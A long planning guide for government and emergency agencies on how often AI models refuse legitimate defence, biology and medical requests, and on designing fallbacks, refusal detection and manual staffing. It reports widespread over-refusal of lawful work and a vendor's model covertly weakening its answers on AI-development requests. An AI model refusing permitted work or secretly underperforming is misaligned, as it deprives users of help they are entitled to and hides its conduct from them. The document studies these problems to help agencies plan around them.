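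Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, on 9 of the 519 questions (1.7%). DeepSeek R1 refused seven, and most models refused none. Some of the refusals concerned rules on when weapons may be fired, where terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to set off violence filters.

Differences between the models cannot explain the gap between the two studies, since some models were tested in both. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of EdgeRunner's questions and none of ARMOR's, while DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% and 1.3%. Much of the gap must come from the questions. EdgeRunner looked for wording that a model might reject, whereas Johns and colleagues reviewed ARMOR's questions by hand to keep violence out, so that keyword filters would not distort the results. Choosing a multiple-choice answer is also a much smaller request than writing a plan, and a question about the legal limits on force is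 less likely to seem suspicious than one about how to use it.

A planner can treat the two results as rough ends of a range. ARMOR suggests that refusals will seldom trouble staff who use a model to look up or practise rules. EdgeRunner's results warn of what may happen when soldiers ask about weapons, terrorism or violence in their own words. If a fraction *h* of an agency's requests resemble EdgeRunner's and the rest resemble ARMOR's, the expected refusal rate for GPT-5 Mini is

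*h* × 94.7% + (1 − *h*) × 0%.

Models would refuse about 2% of the agency's requests if *h* were 2%, and about 28% if *h* were 30%. The agency can learn which is closer only by testing a sample of its own work. An emergency may also raise *h* within hours, as an attack fills the logs with hostile code or planners switch from scheduling supplies to selecting targets.

### Newer models and government versions

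Most of the commercial models in these studies are now out of date. Campbell and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. ARMOR covers models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the newest models EdgeRunner tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, date from late 2025. By May 2026, Weidener and colleagues were testing GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and vendors have released more models since. The old results still apply to an agency that runs the same version, which is quite possible with open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 or gpt-oss-20b.

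Newer models do not necessarily refuse less. In EdgeRunner's test, GPT-4.1 answered 12.5% of the questions and the later GPT-5.2 only 4.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 42.4%. An agency should rerun the same requests after every update and compare the outputs one by one, because the average refusal rate can stay the same even when a model starts refusing requests in an urgent task. The agency can later use these records to help check whether a second vendor's model refuses the same requests.

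Least is known about the model versions that vendors adapt for government. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a Pentagon contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates", to be tested and refined on national security problems. OpenAI said that it had rejected the wording and that the signed agreement did not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The heavily redacted version that the Pentagon released does not describe which requests the models should accept.

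OpenAI has said publicly that it does not give the Pentagon models without safety training. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* describes an agreement under which OpenAI keeps control of its safeguards on the classified network and can run and update classifiers there. Refusals could therefore change even if the model stays the same.

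No large AI company or government seems to have published a refusal test of a government version of a model. EdgeRunner's own models are the only military models with public refusal results, and those results differ by 60 percentage points. Tests of the public ChatGPT or Claude are not a substitute, because a government version may have different training, filters and instructions. A defence agency should ask the vendor for its test results and the requests used, and then run its own test on the classified system before any essential function relies on it.

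## Testing how often models refuse disaster-response and public-health work

Most models answer almost every ordinary medical question, but some block a large share of lawful requests about pathogens, toxins and protein design. A health department or emergency agency can measure its refusal rate the way a defence agency would, and it should also record the source of each block, because filters outside the model cause many of the blocks in biology.

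### Why emergency requests look like misuse

Emergency and health staff have to ask about things that hurt people, so their requests often resemble those of someone planning to cause harm. The examples below are invented.

| Subject | Lawful request | Misuse it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Could this new strain escape the current vaccine? | Making a virus harder to control |
| Toxic releases | How far will chlorine from a derailed tanker drift in this wind? | Choosing where to release a gas |
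| Explosives | Which chemicals in this burning warehouse could explode? | Making a bomb |
| Drug doses | How much of this painkiller is fatal to a small child? | Poisoning someone |
| Crowd control | Where will people get stuck if we close this bridge? | Trapping a crowd |
| Personal data | Which residents on this list depend on oxygen at home? | Finding vulnerable people to rob |

People dealing with an emergency tend to write short messages that leave out why they are asking, which a colleague in the operations room would already know but a model would need to be told.

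### Trained over-refusal and false alarms

A harmless request can fail because the model has learned to decline it (trained over-refusal). It can also fail because a safety classifier wrongly scores it as dangerous (a false alarm), sometimes before the model starts work.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) measured refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider's filter. They gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusals of the routine tasks ranged from 7% to 74%, and in most combinations the filter caused more of them than the model did. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. Testers can tell the two apart because providers mark their blocks. Anthropic's programming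 interface (API) returns "refusal" as the reason for stopping, while OpenAI and xAI return stock phrases.

The filters seemed to react mainly to wording. One routine request was for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, the sort of work that leads to antivenoms. One hazardous request was for a way to produce a protein whose toxicity was apparent only from an attached sequence file. Only the routine request contained the word "toxin". In nearly every combination, refusals were more common for routine tasks than for hidden hazards. Wintermute and colleagues, who work for two biotechnology companies, did not claim that the routine tasks were completely safe, so a cautious developer might block some of them on purpose.

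### Pairing dangerous requests with harmless ones

Early tests of over-refusal used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a process on a computer. XSTest had 250 handwritten questions of this kind, and OR-Bench expanded the method to 80,000. Later tests pair each harmless request with a dangerous one.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 dangerous prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime with a harmless version. One dangerous prompt asks for a modernised version of a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, including how the thieves disable today's security systems. The harmless version asks only for an account of the robbery. The researchers tested 26 models released between May 2024 and April 2025, using a language model to identify refusals of the harmless prompts. They also scored answers to the dangerous prompts from 0 to 100 for how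 much harmful content they contained.

The models refused 4.32% of the harmless prompts on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most (21.8%) but had the lowest risk score (14). DeepSeek R1 refused the fewest (0.6%) but had the highest risk score (78).

Both scores can change greatly from one model version to the next. On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts to the public ones, over-refusal fell from 21.07% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the risk score rose from 13 to 38. The leaderboard models with published over-refusal scores are now old. For a newer model, the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives the developer's own result, which works out to 3.6% of harmless prompts refused.

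These averages probably understate the problem for emergency staff. Many of the harmless twins ask for historical or educational information, which is easier to recognise as innocent than a question about where a gas cloud will go in the next hour. The judge that identified refusals was right only about 95% of the time, so differences of one or two percentage points between models mean little. Agencies that work in several languages could copy the design of *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which varies the language (English or Korean) and the national setting of its paired prompts.

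### Ordinary medical questions

Most models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended questions in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate at 0.44%, mostly because of Swahili and Zulu, where the rate was 1.5% and 2%. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The test counted only outputs that declined openly and gave no useful information, so it would have missed deflections. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models altered medical evidence, and a language model that checked 1,600 sampled outputs found no refusals.

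When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it refused far more biomedical questions than two older Claude models and GPT-5, according to Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. On the written tests, the three other models refused at most 0.4% of questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20% of questions about research abstracts, and 99.4% of requests to suggest a diagnosis for a rare disease.

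The difficulty of the questions does not explain this. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 licensing questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. About 92% of Fable 5's refusals on that exam concerned basic science, such as how a drug or an organ works, compared with 45% of the questions it answered.

The rare-disease refusals are harder to understand. The researchers suspected that the prompt's mention of clinical decision support might have caused them, so they repeated the 1,115 refused requests in plainer language. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them (90.7%). The refusal rate was 99.7% in a collection containing many inherited metabolic diseases of children, and 48.8% in another where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases of adults. (The paper assigns these two rates to the original prompt, but its figures add up to the 1,011 refusals in the repeat.)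 Nothing about an infant's metabolic disease obviously suggests a weapon, so a planner could not have guessed which diagnoses the system would block.

Okonkwo and colleagues also found no sign of the fallback Anthropic had described, in which a weaker Claude model answers a blocked request. The API listed Fable 5 as the model for all 1,945 refused requests, and many of the outputs were blank. An agency that connects its own software to a model should check that any advertised fallback works in that software as well as in the vendor's app.

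### Laboratory work

Public-health laboratories may want help designing proteins for vaccines, tests or treatments. Weidener and colleagues asked 19 models for such designs, changing only the target. The harmless targets were human proteins, and the most dangerous were mainly toxins and proteins from tightly regulated pathogens. The table shows refusal rates for some of the models.

| Model | Harmless target | Most dangerous target |
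|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Grok 4.20 distinguished best between the two kinds of target, whereas Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, without improving on the most dangerous targets, since Opus 4.6 already refused all of those requests. Mistral Large 3 would rarely interrupt a laboratory's work, but it also refused only one of 75 attempts at requests that the researchers thought any model should decline. The requests in the right-hand column also described legitimate research, so refusing all of them is not necessarily correct.

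Refusal rates depend on the type of task as well as the target. For harmless human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

### What developers report about their biology filters

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. In the company's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results should now get through much more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which come up in outbreaks and chemical accidents, still trigger the classifier.

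The announcement does not give the false-alarm rate before or after the change. If the reduction applied equally to the licensing questions, their refusal rate would fall from 17.4% to about 2.6%, but the reduction may have been much smaller for some topics. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, likewise gives only a relative figure for its cybersecurity filters, 60% fewer false alarms.

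Some developers may publish an absolute refusal rate for harmless requests in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Before using the figure, a planner needs to know which requests the developer tested. The rate could be 0.1% across all customers but 30% among virologists, if very few customers are virologists.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even an accurate filter makes mostly wrong decisions when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a state health department sends 20,000 harmless requests in a month, and an intruder using a stolen account sends 10 dangerous ones. The filter catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones:

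0.01 × 20,000 = 200 harmless requests blocked

0.90 × 10 = 9 dangerous requests blocked

Only 9 of the 209 blocks, about 4%, are correct. Catching all ten dangerous requests would raise this share only to 10 in 210, or just under 5%. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.045%, or about one harmless request in 2,200.

The 200 false alarms will be concentrated in some parts of the department's work. If all of them fall among 500 requests about pathogens, the filter blocks 40% of the epidemiologists' questions while everyone else thinks the system works well. In an outbreak, those 500 requests might become 5,000, and the filter would block 2,000 of them.

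The filter blocks about 22 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops, but it may still be worth using if a dangerous request could contribute to an epidemic.

### Why Anthropic accepted the false alarms

Anthropic used similar reasoning when it chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its assessments suggested that the model could give malicious users capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The company judged that the possible catastrophe outweighed the frustration of legitimate users, and that the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months. It also expected blocked users to get an answer from a weaker model, so wrongly blocking a legitimate query would do less harm.

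Harmful and beneficial biology can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research. As a safety margin, its classifier therefore blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

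Results from Wintermute and colleagues give this argument some support. Anthropic's Opus models refused more routine tasks than the other models, but they also refused more tasks with a hidden hazard, so broad blocking did stop some requests that a narrower filter might have missed. However, the most cautious combination still let through more than a third of the hidden hazards, and much of the burden of broad blocking falls on legitimate biologists.

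### Testing with real emergency requests

An emergency agency can learn from the published tests which subjects are likely to trigger refusals and how much models differ. The results don't show how often its own staff will meet a refusal, because the test questions come mostly from exams, research papers, protein databases and professional testers of AI safety. The tests also concentrate on medicine, laboratory biology, weapons and crime, so they give little guidance on requests about evacuation traffic or lists of vulnerable residents.

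The court's account of the CDC's refusals gives too little detail to compare them with these tests. Reports from Fable 5's users point to a risk that exam questions cannot reveal. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, harmless requests triggered the safeguards and some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

An agency can fill the gap with requests from its own incident logs. Testers should keep the originals' abbreviations, spelling mistakes and missing explanations, because a tidied-up request gives the model information it would not have in a real incident. As in a defence test, they should also pair each sensitive request with a similar but dangerous one. For the derailed tanker, they might pair a question about which streets to evacuate with one about where a release would injure the most people.

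### Remedies that leave the safeguards in place

The easiest remedy is to explain the purpose of the request, but this doesn't always help. When Weidener and colleagues used the system message to tell Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, its refusals of harmless requests rose from 41.7% to 61.7%. Palmyra x6's developer had better results with a standard system message. With it, the model scored 67.0 for safety on the dangerous FORTRESS prompts, compared with 58.4 for the model it was built from, and still answered 96.4% of the harmless ones.

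Facts that narrow the task may help more than a claim of authority. Asking for "an evacuation distance for a chlorine leak, for use by the fire service" limits what the model has to provide, while "I am an authorised official" could precede any request.

Vetted accounts let the vendor confirm users' identities in advance. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards, and the company has set up another access programme for advanced biology with the US government. An agency should apply before an emergency and find out who qualifies. A virologist at a state laboratory probably fits the category of life science professional better than a county emergency manager who needs advice on a chemical leak.

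A developer can also train a model to withhold only the dangerous detail. After a chlorine leak, for example, a partial answer could tell responders everything they need to know, including symptoms, first aid and evacuation distances, without explaining how to produce or disperse the gas. Partial answers work less well for laboratory staff, who may need the detail the model withholds.

Partial answers are already common. In Weidener and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro partially answered 64.3% of the requests about the most dangerous targets. The researchers warned that a partial answer might be a full procedure with a disclaimer or a harmless change of subject, and they had not yet checked which. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health support, counts answers that steer the user to another topic as refusals.

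A tester should score a partial answer on its contents. For each sensitive request, staff can list the facts they would need and the details the model should withhold, then check the output against both lists. They should also check that the output indicates that something was left out. A responder who knows something is missing can ask a toxicologist, but one who takes the answer as complete may act without a vital fact.

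## Designing the order of fallbacks after a refusal

Once an agency knows which requests its models tend to refuse, it can decide in advance what should take over and in what order. Otherwise staff have to choose under pressure, and they will probably pick whichever system agrees to do the task. A workable order has seven steps:

1. Detect the refusal.
2. Classify its cause.
3. If the request lacked context, add it and try again once.
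4. Send the task to another model that the agency has approved for it.
5. Use a simpler tool, such as a template or a printed table.
6. Give the task to a person.
7. Stop deliberately, and tell everyone who is waiting for the result.

Few refusals need every step. After a chlorine leak, for example, staff can skip the second model because the guidebook that North American fire crews carry lists evacuation distances. A stop is deliberate if someone with authority decides that the task should not go ahead or that nobody can do it safely. If a task sits unfinished because every system declined it and nobody noticed, the plan has failed.

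The cause of the refusal determines which step comes next.

| Likely cause | Typical sign | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The model asks about the purpose or declines in its own words | Add the facts once |
| False alarm by a filter | A refusal code that names a policy area | Try another approved model |
| Badly designed prompt | The same template fails whatever the subject | Correct the template |
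| Suspended access | Unrelated requests fail too | Use another vendor's model or a person |
| Possibly improper request | The task is outside the user's duties, or the account is behaving oddly | Ask a person before any other system gets the task |

An agency can cause refusals with its own forms, for example by adding a "reasoning" field for its auditors. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, recent Claude models decline requests to reproduce their internal reasoning, and asking the model to fill in a field with that label can be enough to trigger a refusal. Anthropic recommends no substitute model in this case. The remedy is to ask for a short explanation instead.

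Software cannot reliably recognise an improper request. If the cause of a refusal is unclear and the task could seriously harm someone, the plan should send the task to a person.

### Why staff should add context only once

Retrying after a refusal takes time and can make the problem worse. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that refusals will continue in a conversation until the user removes or rewords the request that caused the first one. If an account has recently sent many suspicious requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may run extra safety checks on all its requests, including those on other subjects.

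OpenAI can also suspend access to its most capable cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* mentions a seven-day period and says a suspension may cover the whole organisation if the customer has not given each user a separate identifier. One persistent analyst could therefore cut off every colleague's access during an attack. An agency can reduce this risk by setting up the identifiers beforehand.

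### The time budget

Let *D* be the time from sending the request until staff know that no model will do the task, including any failed retries. Let *H* be the time it takes to hand the task over, *C* the time the substitute needs to complete it, and *M* the maximum tolerable delay. The fallback succeeds only if

*D* + *H* + *C* ≤ *M*.

Shelter allocation at the imaginary state agency can wait two hours. Suppose that 60 evacuees need beds and that four county staff take over from the model. Each placement takes one staff member five minutes, so *C*, the time to place everyone, is 60 × 5 ÷ 4 = 75 minutes. Calling in and briefing the staff takes another 15 minutes. That leaves 120 − 75 − 15 = 30 minutes for *D*.

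| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An officer sends the 60 cases to the model |
| 2 | The contractor's platform shows an empty column, and a program that counts placements raises an alarm |
| 5 | The officer suspects that accounts of domestic violence triggered a filter |
| 8 | A second attempt, with an explanation of the purpose, also fails |
| 18 | Another approved model has produced only general advice on running shelters, so the officer calls the county staff |
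| 33 | The staff start work |
| 108 | They place the last evacuee |

The agency finishes with 12 minutes to spare. If the officer had mistaken the general advice for a useful answer and not realized it until minute 40, the last placement would have come at minute 130, ten minutes late.

Calling the staff at minute 5, while still trying the other model, would have had them ready at minute 20 and finished by minute 95. Calling early means some call-outs will be unnecessary, which matters if the same people are also needed to assess damage. The plan should also require the officer to hand over the task at minute 30, even if another model looks promising.

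### What aircraft and vehicles contribute

Fail-operational systems, which keep working after a fault, rely on redundant channels, monitoring and degraded modes. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, each main flight-control computer has one part that issues commands and another that checks them. If the two disagree, another computer takes over. Some of these computers use different processors and software, so that a single design error is less likely to disable them all. After certain failures, the controls switch to a mode with fewer automatic protections, and the crew get a warning. An automated car that loses a sensor may slow down and pull over instead of stopping in a traffic lane.

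An agency can copy much of this. Its backup should not share the first system's weaknesses, something other than the model should check whether the work is complete, and staff should know when they are using a reduced service.

A plan for refusals can allow more time for checking early in a task than near the deadline. Similarly, when a redundant part fails during an automatic landing, the crew abandon the approach and climb away if the aircraft is above a set height, but continue the landing if it is below.

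An autopilot channel that disagrees with the others is probably faulty, because they all measure the same aircraft. But a model that refuses a task when others accept it may be right. If an official asks three models for the home addresses of everyone who attended an opposition rally, and only one refuses, a majority vote would override the refusal and the official would get the list. Agencies can compare models' answers to check facts, but they should not use a vote to decide whether a task is acceptable.

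### Detecting open and silent refusals

An open refusal is one that staff or software can recognise from the output. A silent refusal, such as a deflection, a blank output or deliberately weakened work, can look like a finished task, so nobody starts the fallback.

Software can miss even an explicit refusal. When a filter blocks a request to a recent Claude model, the interface returns HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success, so monitoring that checks only for errors will not detect the refusal.

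| Event | What the agency's software receives |
|---|---|
| A filter blocks a Claude request | A success code, the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy area |
| Claude itself declines | A success code and ordinary text |
| A Claude request fails an input check | A 400 error |
| A filter blocks one item in a Claude batch job | "Succeeded", with the stop reason "refusal" |
| Anthropic's hosted agent service refuses a turn | An idle session, sometimes with the stop reason for a normal finish |
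| OpenAI restricts a request or account over suspected cyber misuse | The error code "cyber_policy", sometimes partway through an answer |

These codes can change. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* said that Claude's own refusals also return the "refusal" stop reason, but a November copy of the streaming guide lists them as ordinary text. After every update, testers should therefore send a few requests that they know the system will refuse and check that the alarm goes off.

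Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and answers from fallback models separately, and to set an alarm on the difference. If there were 50 refusals and 46 fallback answers, four requests went unanswered. Neither count includes deflections.

A simple completeness check catches blank outputs and many deflections. If 60 cases go in, 60 placements should come out, and a message about evacuation routes should name some roads. Weakened work is much harder to detect because it has the right form.

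Anthropic disclosed in Claude Fable 5's system card that the model would, without telling the user, limit its own effectiveness on requests about building advanced AI. Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the examples included training infrastructure and chip design. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected, the company apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Few emergency agencies would have sent such requests, but the case shows that a vendor can weaken answers without leaving a sign in the output.

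One defence against weakened answers is to mix in test requests whose correct answers the agency already knows. If a model weakens 20% of its answers on a subject, ten independent test requests on that subject have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one weakened answer. The test requests must resemble the sensitive work, and someone has to score the answers carefully enough to notice missing details.

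### What developers ask of models that decline

Anthropic's published rules favour open refusals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says that Claude should make clear when it is not helping with all or part of a task, although it may keep its reasons private. It should not do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. If someone's life is at risk, it should at least give basic safety information or refer the user to emergency services.

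The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and does not fully fit some specialised ones, so an agency with a government version should ask which rules apply to it. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. Fable 5's hidden limits suggest a further gap, since Anthropic added a safeguard that worked in the opposite way to its own rules for model behaviour.

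The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec required models to follow instructions except in categories that call for "refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025). A safe completion leaves out the harmful detail, so staff should check it as they would any other partial answer. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another revision in October. An agency that relies on such rules should record which version it read.

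### Models that take over automatically

Some vendors now build the switch to another model into their products. A developer using Claude can turn on a setting that sends a blocked request to a second Claude model within the same call. By default, Anthropic chooses the second model according to the policy area that triggered the filter. For some areas it recommends none, so the request stays refused. Developers can instead name up to three models, in order, from Anthropic's list of permitted models. For Fable 5 the list contained only Claude Opus 4.8, according to software documentation from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

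The developer has to turn this setting on. That may explain why Okonkwo and colleagues saw no fallback when they tested Fable 5 through the API.

The response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where the switch happened. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute without a new marker. Unless the agency's software displays the model's name, an analyst could spend that hour using a weaker model without knowing it.

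The automatic retry runs only when a filter blocks a request. It does not run when the first model deflects, refuses on its own or is overloaded, or during an outage. If the substitute model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal. An emergency may cause hundreds of blocks at once, so the agency needs enough substitute capacity to handle them. Since every model in the chain comes from Anthropic, the agency also needs another vendor or a manual fallback in case the whole service becomes unavailable.

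OpenAI has used two designs. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it routed suspicious cybersecurity traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that logs showed which model had answered, but at first only a test version of the command-line tool notified users. For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs an extra check that delays the answer, and it may offer a retry on the faster but less capable GPT-5.6 Luna. Users have to choose the retry, so they know about the switch. However, an automated overnight job may have nobody there to choose, and the delay counts towards *D* whether or not someone is there.

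### More limited and more permissive fallbacks

A fallback model can be less capable than the first model and still be more permissive, accepting requests that the first would decline. For example, Opus 4.8 is weaker than Fable 5 but may answer requests that Fable 5's filter blocks. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, reasoning that a weaker model can give an attacker less help.

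This reasoning suits biology and hacking, where harm often depends on expert ability. It is much less reassuring for abuses of power, because a weaker model may be just as good at compiling a list of journalists' addresses or drafting hundreds of letters that threaten voters. An agency therefore cannot assume that a vendor's more limited fallback protects against abuse as well as a refusal would, and should test the fallback with abusive requests too.

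Other products keep most of the capability and remove some of the limits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as lacking the safety classifiers that Fable 5 has. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer risky requests that could serve attack or defence, and restricts it to vetted users. A government team that analyses malware may need to use such a model first.

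A permissive model may also do what the first model was right to refuse, so a sensible plan allows automatic switching to a permissive model only for tasks that the agency has listed and tested, such as reconstructing an attack from logs. A person should approve any other switch, and the time budget has to include the wait for that approval.

### When an agent refuses halfway through a task

A refusal halfway through a task can leave things worse than if the agent had never started. Suppose an agent closes the roads into a flooded district and then declines to send bus drivers the new routes because the message contains residents' medical details. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to raise concerns before a task begins, just as a surgeon should decline an operation instead of abandoning it partway. But a filter may trigger only when the sensitive text appears, so the agency has to prepare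 for a refusal at any step.

The first protection is a record of each step, stored outside the model, that shows which actions the agent has completed and which it has only proposed. If the shelter agent stops after placing 38 of the 60 evacuees, four county staff can place the other 22 in 27.5 minutes. Without the record, they would have to start again, which would take 75 minutes and could give some people two beds.

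Agencies can also make steps reversible. An agent can reserve a bed before confirming it, or draft an alert early and send it last. Each action should carry a unique number so that the receiving system ignores a repeat. Before an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a public warning, a rehearsal with the same data but no real effects may reveal the refusal.

When a filter interrupts a Claude answer that is arriving piece by piece, built-in fallback has a substitute continue from the text already produced. The substitute does not receive the other parts of the answer, such as instructions to use the agency's own software. If that software has already carried out one of those instructions, the substitute may issue it again. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes one type of retry that does not rerun completed actions by tools on Anthropic's servers, but the agency has to prevent its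 own tools from repeating actions. Each agent that receives delegated work also needs its own fallback setting, because the delegating agent's setting does not carry over.

Before handing over a task, the software should stop the original agent from acting, so that it cannot resume while someone else is doing the work. The substitute then needs a short list of what is done, what remains and what is uncertain. Staff should check the uncertain items directly, for example by phoning a shelter to ask whether a booking arrived.

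OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each action against the approved scope and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval. If no review is available, the system should "fail closed", meaning it blocks the action. This protects against an agent that exceeds its authority, but it can also halt a lawful response to an attack when the reviewer is absent. The agency therefore needs a second reviewer on call, with access to the agent's saved record.

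## Keeping staff able to do the work without AI

The last fallback is often a person doing the task by hand. This works only if the agency has enough people with current skills, data they can reach without the AI system, written procedures and permission to work more slowly. Lacking one of these can make the others useless. For example, an experienced caseworker can't assess a claim if the model has become the only way to search the files.

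### What a manual fallback needs

Staff who normally ask a model for the facts may forget where the agency keeps them. They need an ordinary search tool, a printed list of telephone numbers and their own log-ins to the source records. They should use the log-ins from time to time, because unused accounts often expire.

A written procedure should suit someone who knows the subject but hasn't done the task by hand for a year. It should say where the data is, what steps to follow, what the minimum acceptable result is and who checks it. CyIO's *Operational Continuity*, guidance from Iowa State University, recommends practising a disruption first and writing the plan afterwards. That order makes sense here because the people who wrote the original instructions may have left, and nobody else will know which steps are missing until someone tries them.

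Staff need permission to work slowly because managers may have set the current deadlines when the model was doing most of the work. Staff who try to meet those deadlines by hand will probably skip checks, so a named manager needs the power to extend deadlines, accept shorter reports and suspend less urgent work. Erika Dinnie, who led continuity planning for a US agency's computer systems and now works for a vendor, warns in Nextgov's *When the storm hits* that unclear authority can paralyse an organisation in a crisis.

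### Three people or a hundred

Suppose a model handles 1,200 tasks a day and a trained person needs 40 minutes to do one by hand. On eight-hour shifts of 480 minutes, the agency needs

Staff = tasks per day × 40 ÷ 480.

If the model refuses 3% of the 1,200 daily tasks, people have to do 36 of them, which takes three staff. If the vendor withdraws the model, people have to do all 1,200, which takes 100 staff.

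Both figures are minimums. If all 36 refusals arrive together and each task has a two-hour limit, the agency needs 12 people at once. Filling 100 posts seven days a week with employees who work five days takes 140 people, before allowing for leave and sickness. A plan with ample staff for refusals can therefore fail completely when the vendor withdraws.

| | Some refusals | Vendor withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
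| Staff | 3 on duty and others on call | As many trained people as the agency can find, up to 100 |
| Where they come from | The team that uses the model | Other teams, recent retirees and neighbouring agencies |
| Work they do | Every refused task that is proper to do | The most urgent tasks |
| Deadlines | Normal | Extended for everything that can wait |
| Who starts the plan | The shift supervisor | The official responsible for the function |

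Few agencies will keep 100 people in reserve, so a withdrawal plan needs triage, which means deciding in advance which tasks to do and which to leave. The maximum tolerable delays on the agency's map of essential functions provide the order. Suppose the 1,200 tasks divide as follows:

| Maximum tolerable delay | Tasks per day | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 120 | 10 |
| One week | 360 | 30 |
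| One month or more | 720 | 60 |

With 20 trained people, the agency can do 240 tasks a day. Ten people keep up with the same-day work, and the other ten complete 120 of each day's 360 tasks that can wait a week. The queue of waiting tasks grows by 240 a day, and the first task becomes overdue after about ten and a half days. The agency has until then to find another 20 people, which is much easier than finding 80.

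If the withdrawal lasted 18 days, as the export controls on Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026, and the agency found no more staff, 17,280 delayed tasks would be waiting at the end. Some would have become urgent while they waited, so supervisors need to re-sort the queue every few days.

Handling refused tasks can also prepare staff for a withdrawal of the AI system. If the same three people always do these tasks, nobody else gets any practice. With 60 people taking turns in the three posts, each spends one working day in 20 there and does about 12 tasks by hand. The refused tasks will be unusual, so supervisors should add some ordinary work. Whoever takes over a task also needs to know that the model refused it.

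### Hospitals on paper

Some of the best measurements of what happens when an organisation suddenly has to work by hand come from hospitals hit by ransomware, malicious software that locks computer systems until the victim pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links a list of attacks on US hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It compares each attacked hospital with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, which are probably more similar to it than hospitals that were never attacked.

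In the first week of a ransomware attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17–24%, then recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. This increase is relative, so if 3 in 100 such patients would normally die, about 4 in 100 would die with an attack. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023), before the paper had passed peer review, that dying in hospital was still very unlikely.

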